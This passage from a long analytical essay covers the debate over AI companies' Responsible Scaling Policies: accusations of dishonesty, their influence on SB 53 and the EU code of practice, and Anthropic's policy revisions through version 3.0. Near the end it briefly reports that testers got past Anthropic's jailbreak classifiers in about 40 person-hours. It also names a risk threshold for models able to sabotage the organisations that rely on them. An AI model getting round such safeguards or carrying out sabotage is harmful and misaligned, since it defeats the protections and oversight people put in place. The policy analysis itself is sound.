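Several people denied that it was dishonest to support an RSP while preferring a halt. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared it to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because $15 is more likely to pass. This is honest as long as the campaigner doesn't misrepresent the preference for $20 elsewhere. Greenblatt compared it to arguing for partial cuts in nuclear weapons without adding each time that world peace would be better. He conceded that the public knows less about what AI researchers want than about the appeal of peace.

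His concession matters because a listener can easily guess that a campaigner who asks for $15 would like more. A minister who heard a leading safety researcher recommend RSPs in 2023 had no similar reason to guess that the researcher would have preferred a worldwide halt.

Others objected to the definition of lying. Daniel Filan pointed out that if he took an iron supplement once a week without mentioning it, people would predictably assume that he didn't take one. Nobody would call that a lie, and an honest person can't list every unusual fact about themselves. In a follow-up post, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour called some of the feedback disappointing, including the claim that lies of omission cannot be lies because they need the qualifier "of omission". One person had based this argument on the courtroom oath to tell the whole truth. Filan's example shows that the definition is too broad,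 but leaving the danger of human extinction out of a discussion of AI policy is a major omission.

A participant in the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that people who do not state their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest, but she thought the talk of lying and cowardice was wrong. She had once made much the same complaints as Leahy and Alfour, but became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington.

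### Did people hold the belief?

The commenter titotal suggested that many people at Open Philanthropy and the companies did not believe all AGI progress should stop, and that this was a simpler explanation for why they had not said so. Critics who treated silence as evidence of a hidden belief would mistake real disagreement for dishonesty. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy could settle the matter by publishing its estimates of the risk.

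Greenblatt did publish his, as replies to Leahy and Alfour, with a warning that he had not considered the numbers carefully.

| What happens | Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of doom |
|---|---|
| His overall estimate | 35% |
| An executive order pauses scaling in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulator, created by law in 2024, requires something like RSPs and reviews developers' safety arguments | 5% |
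| Strong international coordination pauses all AI-related progress for at least ten years, starting with hardware | 3% |

These estimates cover whole scenarios, so they partly reflect other good things that would probably be happening in a world able to adopt such policies. Still, they show that someone can put the danger well above 10% without thinking that only a halt would reduce it. Greenblatt preferred the regulator to a pause on scaling by a wide margin, and thought it nearly as good as the full international halt. But he gave no figure for RSPs that companies adopt voluntarily, so his estimates support legislation but leave open how much good it did to praise the policies that companies had actually written.

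Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano at ARC, objected to the accusation of bad faith. He thought people should not make such accusations without very strong evidence, because they cannot continue an argument with someone whose words they treat as calculated moves. He found very little evidence in the essay that Christiano was hiding his beliefs to promote RSPs.

Neyman also described a truck driving around Parliament Square in London for ControlAI. It showed a clip of Christiano putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the overall chance of doom at 50%, with the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control" on the back. Neyman considered this an attack on Christiano, but Habryka thought it mostly used him as a credible source for a number. Either way, the campaigners could use the clip only because Christiano had stated his fears in public. ControlAI did not disclose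 on its website who ran the group until some time after 18 October, when it named Miotti, of Conjecture, as director.

### Two reasons for not supporting a pause

Hubinger thought people should be clear about the risk but saw no duty to call for a pause. He noted that the heads of the leading companies had signed a public statement on the danger of extinction. In reply to Leahy and Alfour, he argued that scientists helped the cause of climate policy by saying that climate change was real, but that campaigners did substantial harm when they pressed scientists to add that shrinking the economy would solve it. He granted that a magic button that halved consumption probably would solve climate change, but he did not think scientists should have to endorse a policy they considered unworkable just because it would succeed in theory.

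One commenter answered by separating two reasons for not supporting a pause:

- A pause would be bad, because governments would carry it out poorly.
- A pause would be good, better even than the policy the speaker is promoting, but it won't happen.

According to this commenter, Yudkowsky, Soares and PauseAI objected to people keeping quiet about the second reason, not to people openly giving the first. An official who hears the first can weigh it like any other policy argument. The second is a forecast of what officials will do, and if enough experts stay silent because of it, they help make it come true. Filan made the same point when Greenblatt doubted that countries would cooperate on a halt. Filan agreed that they might not, but said they certainly couldn't if nobody told them a halt would be better.

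Another critic drew a similar distinction between describing a policy and endorsing it, arguing that a researcher can say in one statement that a global halt would work and that a different policy is more likely to succeed in practice. When someone objected that this is a lot of nuance for the general public, the critic conceded this about the public but not about policymakers, and asked only that every detailed statement on regulation include the point. In the critic's view, everyone with real influence on policy should know that many experts saw a well-designed pause as the ideal and doubted only whether the world could achieve it.

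This was a much smaller request than Leahy and Alfour's, and hard to refuse. The minimum-wage comparison requires the same thing, since the campaigner in that example has to be open about the $20. A commenter gave another reason for candour. If an AI caused destruction on the scale of the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts who then said they had seen it coming would have to explain to the government why they had not warned it.

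### What people said after the criticism

By the end of October, Christiano and Karnofsky had both written that a well-enforced global pause would be safer than RSPs alone. Christiano's post appeared on the same day as Leahy and Alfour's essay, but he said he had written it the week before at several people's request, so it can't have been a response to their attack. He added that he had often said building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, usually with the caveat that this would be costly and politically difficult. Within days, Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him.

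ARC Evals (now METR) amended its post on 26 October, a month after publishing it. In the amended version, it says it expects that voluntary commitments won't be enough to contain the risks, and describes RSPs as a first step that companies could take themselves. It also says it never designed RSPs for policymakers or meant them as a substitute for regulation. The amended post does not contain the phrase "pragmatic middle ground", though neither side in the argument two days earlier had disputed that ARC Evals used it.

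According to a footnote, the reason for the change was that some readers had feared ARC Evals would seem to regard RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, global and reliable pause. The main text contains a response to the concern about regulation. The footnote includes only a statement that views on an immediate pause vary within ARC Evals, with links to the opinions of Christiano and Beth Barnes, who led the group, but no summary of them.

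Campos asked Karnofsky to put something like his own statement about pausing at the top of the ARC Evals post. Karnofsky replied that the group had made edits in that direction and referred him to the footnote. When Campos complained that Karnofsky's compromise ignored everyone more pessimistic, Karnofsky answered that compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress.

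So criticism did quickly produce clearer statements, but it's harder to attribute them to the accusation of lying. Christiano had responded to ordinary requests, and ARC Evals cited feedback from worried readers, a description that fits Campos at least as well as Leahy and Alfour.

### The name

The policies' name alone could be enough for the second step of the legitimacy argument, since an official may hear "responsible scaling" without ever reading a policy. One commenter feared that the public would take the phrase to mean that it was as safe as possible to keep pushing ahead. The commenter wanted people to hear instead that companies were taking huge risks because politicians had failed to coordinate.

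Campos suggested calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments", which drops the claim that the scaling is responsible and makes clear that nobody can enforce the promise. Christiano conceded that the existing name might be wrong, but he didn't think this made the policies less worthwhile.

The word "scaling" at least describes what the company intends to do, and "safety commitments" might reassure a busy minister just as much as "responsible scaling" does. METR has since adopted "frontier AI safety policies" as its general term, while Anthropic has kept the original name. METR's term drops "responsible" and "scaling", as Campos wished, but it also omits "voluntary", the only cautionary word in his version.

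### Testing for safety-washing

Safety measures are safety-washing only if they do little and make the activity look better than it is. Christiano's critics and supporters disagreed about how much the measures could do. Amodei's speech contains some evidence from Anthropic's side about the appearance of safety.

| Sign of safety-washing | What would count against it | Evidence around the time of the summit |
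|---|---|---|
| The policy costs the company almost nothing | It changes budgets, hiring or schedules | Amodei said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, and a co-founder half of theirs. Several safety and security teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 |
| The company conceals the gaps | It states them where officials will see them | Amodei told governments that the ASL-3 standard for released models would require research breakthroughs. He gave no probability that the policy would fail |
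| The company uses the policy to resist stricter measures | It asks for stricter measures itself | Mixed. Amodei dismissed a halt on a podcast, then asked governments to build binding rules from the best parts of RSPs |
| Readers come away less worried than the people who wrote the policy | Readers' estimates of the risk match the writers' | None of the participants had measured this |

The costs in the first row count against the view that Anthropic's policy was only publicity, but they come from the company's own account and show that it made an effort, not that it reduced the danger. The last row matters most to the legitimacy argument, because a company could spend a great deal on safeguards, describe their faults honestly and still leave officials with the impression that the problem is under control.

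### Were officials misled?

The clearest proof would be a minister's letter, a meeting record or later testimony in which an official gave RSPs as the reason for not considering a halt. Researchers could also show one group of officials a description of RSPs with experts' names attached, show another group the same description along with those experts' views on a global pause, and ask both how dangerous they think scaling is. Neither Leahy and Alfour nor the people who answered them produced either kind of evidence.

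There is better evidence that officials adopted the language. METR's post cites a California state senator's press release and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, as examples of politicians discussing responsible scaling. The British government used similar words in its request to companies before the summit. The phrase spread quickly, but a minister could use it and still think scaling is dangerous.

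Leahy and Alfour's reports of their own meetings are more direct and fit the argument well, but they come from campaigners with a stake in it and name no officials. Campos added that, just before the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, a very senior person in AI governance had called the letter stupid and said it would make later policy work much harder. If he remembered this correctly, some insiders discouraged others from asking for a pause rather than just staying silent about it.

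Eli Tyre had spoken to a number of people in AI policy while evaluating a grant. In a reply to Leahy and Alfour, he wrote that people commonly argued for regulation by citing bioweapons, a danger they believed in. AI takeover worried them more, he said, but they left it out because it sounded too strange. He regarded this as normal politics. He thought it would become a lie only if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they understated the risk. He suspected that many would, but said he had no specific evidence.

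Habryka offered a possible example from a Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters asked how concerned people should be about catastrophic risks from AI, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, answered that he did not know. Arthur Conmy thought the senator had been asking about timing. Ben Pace noted that Peters had used the word "apocalyptic" and that two other witnesses had already played down such risks, so Matheny had a clear chance to disagree. Pace called his answer hiding rather than lying. Conmy then mostly agreed that Matheny had intentionally avoided discussing the risk. But none of them knew what Matheny believed, and Tyre's criticism depended on guessing.

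A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described a similar moment with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then asked about jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman had not revealed his worst fear. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world", but did not mention extinction.

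Both hearings are good evidence that legislators could ask almost directly about the greatest danger and get a weaker answer than some experts would have given. But they took place before the first RSP existed, so they can't show that RSPs made this worse. The policies may have given officials a new reason to feel reassured, or they may have been the first documents in which a company told governments that it might have to stop.

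## Did voluntary policies lead to regulation or delay it?

In 2023 Christiano wrote that he thought RSPs made regulation easier, and that he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made it harder. Karnofsky and Hubinger also thought RSPs made regulation easier. Critics expected governments to settle for whatever the companies had already accepted. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that build on company safety policies, so we can compare both predictions with what those rules require.

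### What each side expected

Christiano did not think voluntary policies were enough. He expected that some companies would never adopt them and that nobody would adequately oversee those that did. But he thought RSPs would show governments what companies could already do, which might justify requiring the same of every company. He also thought companies would gain experience with the procedures that regulation needed, and that their promises would help legitimise the idea that safe development might require serious precautions.

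He admitted that he was not a policy expert and was relying on his impression that people with more experience broadly agreed. He also said that he had mostly advocated RSPs in settings where the likely alternative was doing less.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described his original hope that governments would treat the companies' practices as a minimum if political will turned out to be strong. If it turned out to be weak, he thought, those practices might be the best anyone could get. This was a sensible hedge, but it makes his prediction hard to test because both strict and lax laws would fit it.

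Hubinger told one critic that enacting RSPs in policy would make it "easier not harder" to get better regulation later. He thought the critic disagreed mainly because the critic believed AI would advance extremely fast. Someone who believes this may expect governments to have only one chance to regulate, so that a weak first law would also be the last. Hubinger thought a single chance was unlikely and expected opportunities to revise the rules. Another commenter doubted that revision would go far enough, expecting regulators to adapt only in response to concrete new evidence of a problem.

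Wasil reported that some people suspected RSP supporters of deliberately diluting the policy debate. He was not convinced, but he thought suspicion was reasonable when companies that were scaling proposed a policy that let them keep scaling. One reader of Christiano's post went further, writing that RSPs supported regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The reader thought that Anthropic had invented its own framework and ignored more comprehensive ones, and that lobbying governments to enforce Anthropic's framework would therefore make things worse.

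In 2024 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that self-regulation can serve an industry in two ways. It can persuade a government that no strict law is necessary. If a law is coming anyway, the industry can propose standards that it won't find too burdensome. The writer compared two industries that had set their own standards:

- After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It carried out intensive plant inspections, introduced new training and safety drills, and worked closely with the government's regulator.
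- The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme attracted many companies but enforced its standards weakly.

The writer expected RSPs to turn out more like Responsible Care by default, because AI companies guard their methods closely and there is less agreement about good safety practice. The writer predicted that if governments built on RSPs, companies could still do largely as they liked as long as they could show that they were running the right tests.

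### How other companies took up the idea

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both used the same basic method as Anthropic's earlier policy, but they set separate thresholds for each type of danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, whereas Anthropic had given each model one overall safety level.

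Later that May, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. On paper this was a commitment to pause under certain conditions, and many more companies had made it than had published an RSP.

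The existing policies fell short of this, since most still set no limit on risk. The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the Seoul commitments addressed some of the gaps more clearly, but could not tell which companies would carry them out.

In another online discussion, one participant expected an RSP to do more than set thresholds. If a developer did not yet know how to make models safe beyond some point, the participant said, it had to promise not to approach that point until it had published a new policy and given the public a chance to examine it. Someone replied that no existing policy met this standard, and complained that they all let company leaders decide when safeguards were sufficient without committing to explain why.

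Companies continued to adopt policies all the same. By September 2025, OpenAI was on the second version of its framework and Google DeepMind on the third, and Meta and xAI had published theirs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). But METR counted twelve companies with a policy by December 2025, which implies that at least four of the sixteen Seoul signatories still had none ten months after their deadline.

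### California and New York

A law could require a company to publish a safety policy, follow it, let outsiders audit it, or stop at a threshold. Only a requirement to stop would turn a conditional pause into law.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American state law specifically about the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. Large frontier developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for their frontier models, and review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature said developers must also publish a transparency report before they deploy a new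 frontier model.

The law's most important addition to a voluntary policy is the requirement that the company "comply with" it. Before 2026, a company that broke its own RSP risked embarrassment, but now the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. Christiano and Hubinger had hoped for something like this when they argued that governments could build on what companies had already written.

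But the company still writes the framework. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), described SB 53 as requiring more transparency about how developers define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set those thresholds or require an outside audit. California can penalise a company for breaking a promise to stop only if the company's framework contains that promise.

In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and convened a working group. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

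New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A commenter on Karnofsky's post said that the act and SB 53 both require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice explaining how companies could meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

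Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign can show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview also stated that the Commission could enforce these parts of the Act from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them.

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, looks much like an RSP with a regulator added. A company that signs it has to do the following:

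1. Write a framework that divides each main risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the company's current model.
2. Describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that reaches a new one.
3. Give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, and do the same after every update, with a record of what changed and why.
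4. Assess each risk before putting a model on the market, and decide whether it is acceptable after allowing a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail.
5. Proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold or recall it.
6. Explain to the AI Office in detail why it considered the risks acceptable, and what would make that explanation no longer hold.

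Several of these rules address earlier criticisms of RSPs. The third would give the AI Office the record of changes that Stelling and colleagues wanted, though the public might not see it. The fourth requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, as Campos had urged. But the estimate may be a word such as "moderate", so a company can comply without giving the numbers he thought essential.

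The code also requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These rules give outsiders a better chance of finding a dangerous ability than SB 53 does, though mostly after the model is on the market.

| Requirement | SB 53 | EU code, for companies that sign |
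|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | Yes | The company must give the AI Office the full text |
| Follow the policy | Yes, or face a civil penalty | Yes, and assess at least once a year whether it has done so |
| Let outsiders check | No required audit | Yes, by giving independent evaluators access to released models |
| Stop at a threshold | Only if the company's own framework says so | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable by criteria that it wrote and justified |

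### Is the fifth rule a conditional pause?

Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain circumstances. A commenter asked whether the EU code did not already require that. The commenter noted that companies use the methods of an RSP to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and asked what further regulation would have prevented Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. The commenter also claimed that every major developer had agreed to comply with the code, but Meta had refused to sign it.

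The commenter had a good point about the wording. The fifth rule covers development as well as release, so a company that found an unacceptable risk during training would have to stop until it dealt with the problem. This is the closest any of these governments has come to requiring a conditional pause.

The EU code's safety chapter is still much weaker than the regulation Hubinger described in 2023, because the same company writes the criteria, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model passes. The AI Office could reject a company's explanation, and from August 2026 the Commission could enforce that decision with a recall. But the office needs enough people who can judge the explanation. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of the chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody at the office was responsible for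 tracking frontier AI development and considering what it meant for the office's work.

### Two assessments from early 2026

Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 post for the research group GovAI, that company frameworks had served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Hubinger seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in February 2026, in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that his case for RSPs had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, and that this was "now extremely unlikely to happen". He advised people to put less weight on that case, and said Anthropic's new policy relied on transparency instead.

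Williams and Freund described where the laws got their form. Lawmakers could have started with limits on computing power or with the methods of the nuclear industry, but SB 53 and the EU code both begin with a framework that the company writes. Hubinger judged the laws against his hope that they would make companies stop at dangerous capabilities until they could pass tests that did not yet exist. Lawmakers could therefore adopt the format of an RSP without the requirement to stop, which mattered most to him.

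Karnofsky's account supports both assessments. He thought that a requirement to have something like an RSP was a substantial part of the most promising regulation that had passed or come close to passing, but he saw no comparable progress towards requiring a pause.

Williams and Freund's claim needs a qualification for Europe. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the first RSP, and the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is based on the computing power used to train a model rather than on the model's capabilities. The company frameworks influenced the code of practice more than they influenced the Act itself, and Williams and Freund note in a footnote to their post that the details are in the code.

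By August 2025, regulation was also influencing voluntary policies. That month METR (2025), whose staff had first described RSPs, published a template for company safety frameworks that drew mainly on the EU code and only secondarily on policies companies had already published.

The new laws did not prevent Anthropic from removing its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but allows the company to change it. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic had also written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The document that a state enforces therefore need not be the company's RSP.

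### A minimum that became the limit

The lesson Karnofsky drew from these policy discussions sounds much like the critics' prediction. He found that officials cared enormously about which safety practices were feasible without unduly slowing the AI industry, so it was much easier to require something developers already did than something nobody had tried. He hoped that companies would adopt more and more measures that did not slow them down, and that governments would then make those measures compulsory.

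Basing laws on what companies already do could still produce useful regulation. Companies now have to publish more about their models and report serious incidents, and if they adopt better safeguards, the law may come to require those too. But a pause slows a company down by definition, so this process is very unlikely to lead to one. The practices that Karnofsky hoped would be a minimum for regulation became close to the most that governments would require.

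He did not think this had to last. Anthropic's new policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, which he wanted to have ready in case political will suddenly increased. He had in mind something like the American system for approving medicines. AI developers would have to make a case that the risks were low, but could choose how to make it.

A company that believes safety depends on rules binding every developer has a strong reason to campaign for them. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had done less than its own argument implied it should, though they recognised that the political climate was difficult. Responding to similar criticism under Karnofsky's post, a defender of the company said that Anthropic had supported regulation, funded political groups that favoured it and opposed attempts to block state AI laws. A critic welcomed that opposition but replied that none of the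 measures Anthropic supported would force it into the kind of costly decision a pause would involve.

### Did RSPs use up effort that could have gone elsewhere?

Habryka thought RSPs had delayed regulation more indirectly. In the same discussion he estimated that about 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding had gone into plans based on conditional commitments, including the development of capability evaluations at groups such as METR. He thought people should have spent that effort explaining the danger of extinction to policymakers and asking for measures that would slow AI immediately, such as legal liability for harm, taxes on chips and a moratorium on new data centres. He had never seen a workable proposal for making a legal requirement depend on the result of a capability evaluation.

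Karnofsky disagreed. He said that work on evaluations had begun before RSPs and had other uses, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither evaluations nor RSPs. He had seen almost no interest in slowing AI immediately, and more interest in rules based on testing. He thought the disappointing record was even stronger evidence against campaigns for an immediate pause than against RSPs. Habryka replied that he had not been comparing RSPs with a pause in 2023, which he had never thought feasible. He would have been surprised, he said, if many strong measures had passed so soon. He conceded that he had overstated some of his figures, and estimated that the policy accounted for perhaps 15–20% of the safety-related work at Anthropic.

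The two men also interpreted the European rules differently. Habryka counted the AI Act as direct regulation because its duties apply to every frontier developer, whether or not a test has shown danger. Yet the code of practice relies on capability tiers much like those in an RSP. Both descriptions are partly right, since companies must assess and report risks from the start, but whether they may proceed depends on the results. Another participant, who had campaigned for a conditional treaty and would gladly have accepted an unconditional one, saw no political support for either.

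### What lawmakers would have done without RSPs

Nobody can know what these laws would have looked like if companies had never published RSPs. The EU was already committed to regulating AI, so it would probably have imposed some duties on frontier developers. Without company frameworks to copy, the people drafting its code might have borrowed stricter methods from another industry, as Campos wanted. They might also have written something vaguer, or faced more resistance from companies that had never tried working under such a framework.

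The timing doesn't settle the matter either. Karnofsky thought the prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak when ARC Evals proposed RSPs in September 2023. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had begun to warn publicly of catastrophe a few months earlier, and the UK summit and an American executive order on AI followed that autumn. If political will declined afterwards for other reasons, RSPs may have preserved some regulation that would otherwise have failed. But critics can use the same dates to argue that RSPs gave governments an easier option when they were most willing to consider a hard one. No government faced similar political pressure without its AI companies offering such policies, so there is no comparison case that could separate these explanations.

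## Would a company stop when its own policy said so?

Governments have left companies to write their own thresholds, so a conditional pause still depends mostly on a company keeping its promise. In 2023 Habryka doubted that Anthropic's conditions would ever make it stop, because the company could finish its list of security measures and carry on. Supporters of the policy saw nothing wrong with that, since they wanted companies to avoid a pause by building safeguards in time. Christiano had said that the goal was to never need one.

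A company's promise to stop applies only if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, so a company that never stops may still have kept its promise. Anthropic came to expect that this could happen at the levels above ASL-3, and it withdrew the promise in February 2026, before reaching them.

### The competitor clause

ARC Evals had foreseen one reason why a company might not stop. If careful developers slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead, RSPs could increase the risk. The 2023 post, which METR still publishes, suggested that companies write a competitor clause into their policies. A company could then keep scaling past its own limits in some situations, if it met these conditions:

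- It believes that other developers' continued scaling poses an unacceptably high risk.
- It has exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive campaigning for regulation.
- It keeps working with governments on immediate measures to limit scaling by every developer, including itself.
- It tells its employees, its board and the authorities that it is using the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe.

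The last condition would have been hard on the company, which would have had to admit that its own systems posed an immediate danger of catastrophe and answer for its decision to proceed. A government that received such an admission would at least know that the voluntary system had failed.

Karnofsky had helped ARC Evals with the original post, but by 2026 he thought the clause rested on a mistake. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that it assumed a single danger threshold, which a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk yet late enough to persuade governments to act. He now expected a long "grey zone" in which a company couldn't show that its models were safe or convince others that they were dangerous. He feared that if a company invoked the clause in that zone, nobody would be alarmed, and its rivals would learn that they could scrap a commitment as soon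 as it became inconvenient.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. But it gave itself more room to judge when those safeguards were due. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) lists the main differences from version 1.0:

- Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.
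- It turned the threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get more testing, and Anthropic would prepare stronger safeguards faster, but the model would no longer need them automatically.
- It replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.
- It could wait six months instead of three between full assessments, and no longer had to leave a sixfold safety margin in effective compute.
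- An ASL now meant a set of safeguards and no longer a class of models. For ASL-3, Anthropic specified what the safeguards had to achieve and left the measures open.

The affirmative case moved some of the burden of proof onto the company, as Miotti and Wasil had wanted, but the checkpoint loosened a requirement on it. Hubinger had quoted the numerical test for autonomy to Wasil, among other conditions, as evidence that Anthropic's policy was explicit. After 13 months, the test stopped being a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought autonomy at that level was dangerous enough to require ASL-3.

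Anthropic also disclosed that it had not always followed version 1.0 to the letter. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that these failures had created minimal risk at most. It began tracking the missing techniques, but it relaxed the rules on test timing and the margin.

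Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, dated 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research in two, one for fully automating entry-level work and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had a model at the level below. Christiano had praised that promise in 2023 because it meant Anthropic could not scale past ASL-3 without saying what ASL-4 was. Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous abilities do not come grouped in discrete levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

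Version 2.2, released on 14 May 2025, narrowed the list of people whom ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. It argued that the danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

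This was a reasonable argument about that danger, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it first had to meet the standard. Karnofsky later wrote that some people at the company had thought they were trying to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time they had. He thought Anthropic could probably have met the lower standard without its most prominent new security measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its network.

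None of these versions removed the promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a convincing case that its model posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards were ready, so the company did not have to stop. The activation is the best evidence that an RSP can change what a company does.

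The most important new safeguards were classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that researchers had prioritized them largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate to make the classifiers work. Engineers had to build them into the product and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get the companies that resell Claude to run the same checks. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something like an RSP, though he was unsure that the goal deserved so much effort.

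Anthropic also wrote a report explaining why it believed it met the standard. Afterwards, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

Habryka was less impressed, because he believed that anyone could jailbreak any model with about ten hours of work, which would barely delay someone serious about building a biological weapon. Someone pointed out that the public example he relied on involved sarin, a chemical weapon that Anthropic had excluded from the extra protections. A member of the team behind the example acknowledged missing the footnote about this exclusion. The team had since got past the biology filters too, with something like 40 person-hours of work, and Anthropic had fixed the weakness. Another commenter added that an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to catch. On this evidence,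 the safeguards delay a skilled attacker by days instead of hours, a real obstacle but a small one for a project that might take months.

The activation did much less for the policy's public purpose. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic said that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that they were safe, but that the results did not show they were dangerous either. Laboratory studies might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time researchers finished one.

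### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. The company rewrote the whole document and separated what it would do alone from what it thought every developer should do. The table follows the text of version 3.1, which Anthropic issued five weeks later and described as mostly a clarification.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every developer |
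|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, and advise governments on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
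| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily, if it tried | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors it | Make a strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate the work of top research teams, or dramatically speed it up | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess alignment systematically, and publish externally reviewed reports | Make strong arguments that neither powerful states, nor the company's own insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

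Anthropic wrote of its own recommendations as a whole that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It expected to meet the ones for known weapons and for sabotage, but did not guarantee that it would. For the most capable models, it aimed only to lead the industry in reducing risk.

Anthropic added two new kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for the company's safety work. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its own progress and tries not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. By 2 April it had launched the security research projects it had promised and finished a review of how long it should keep data.

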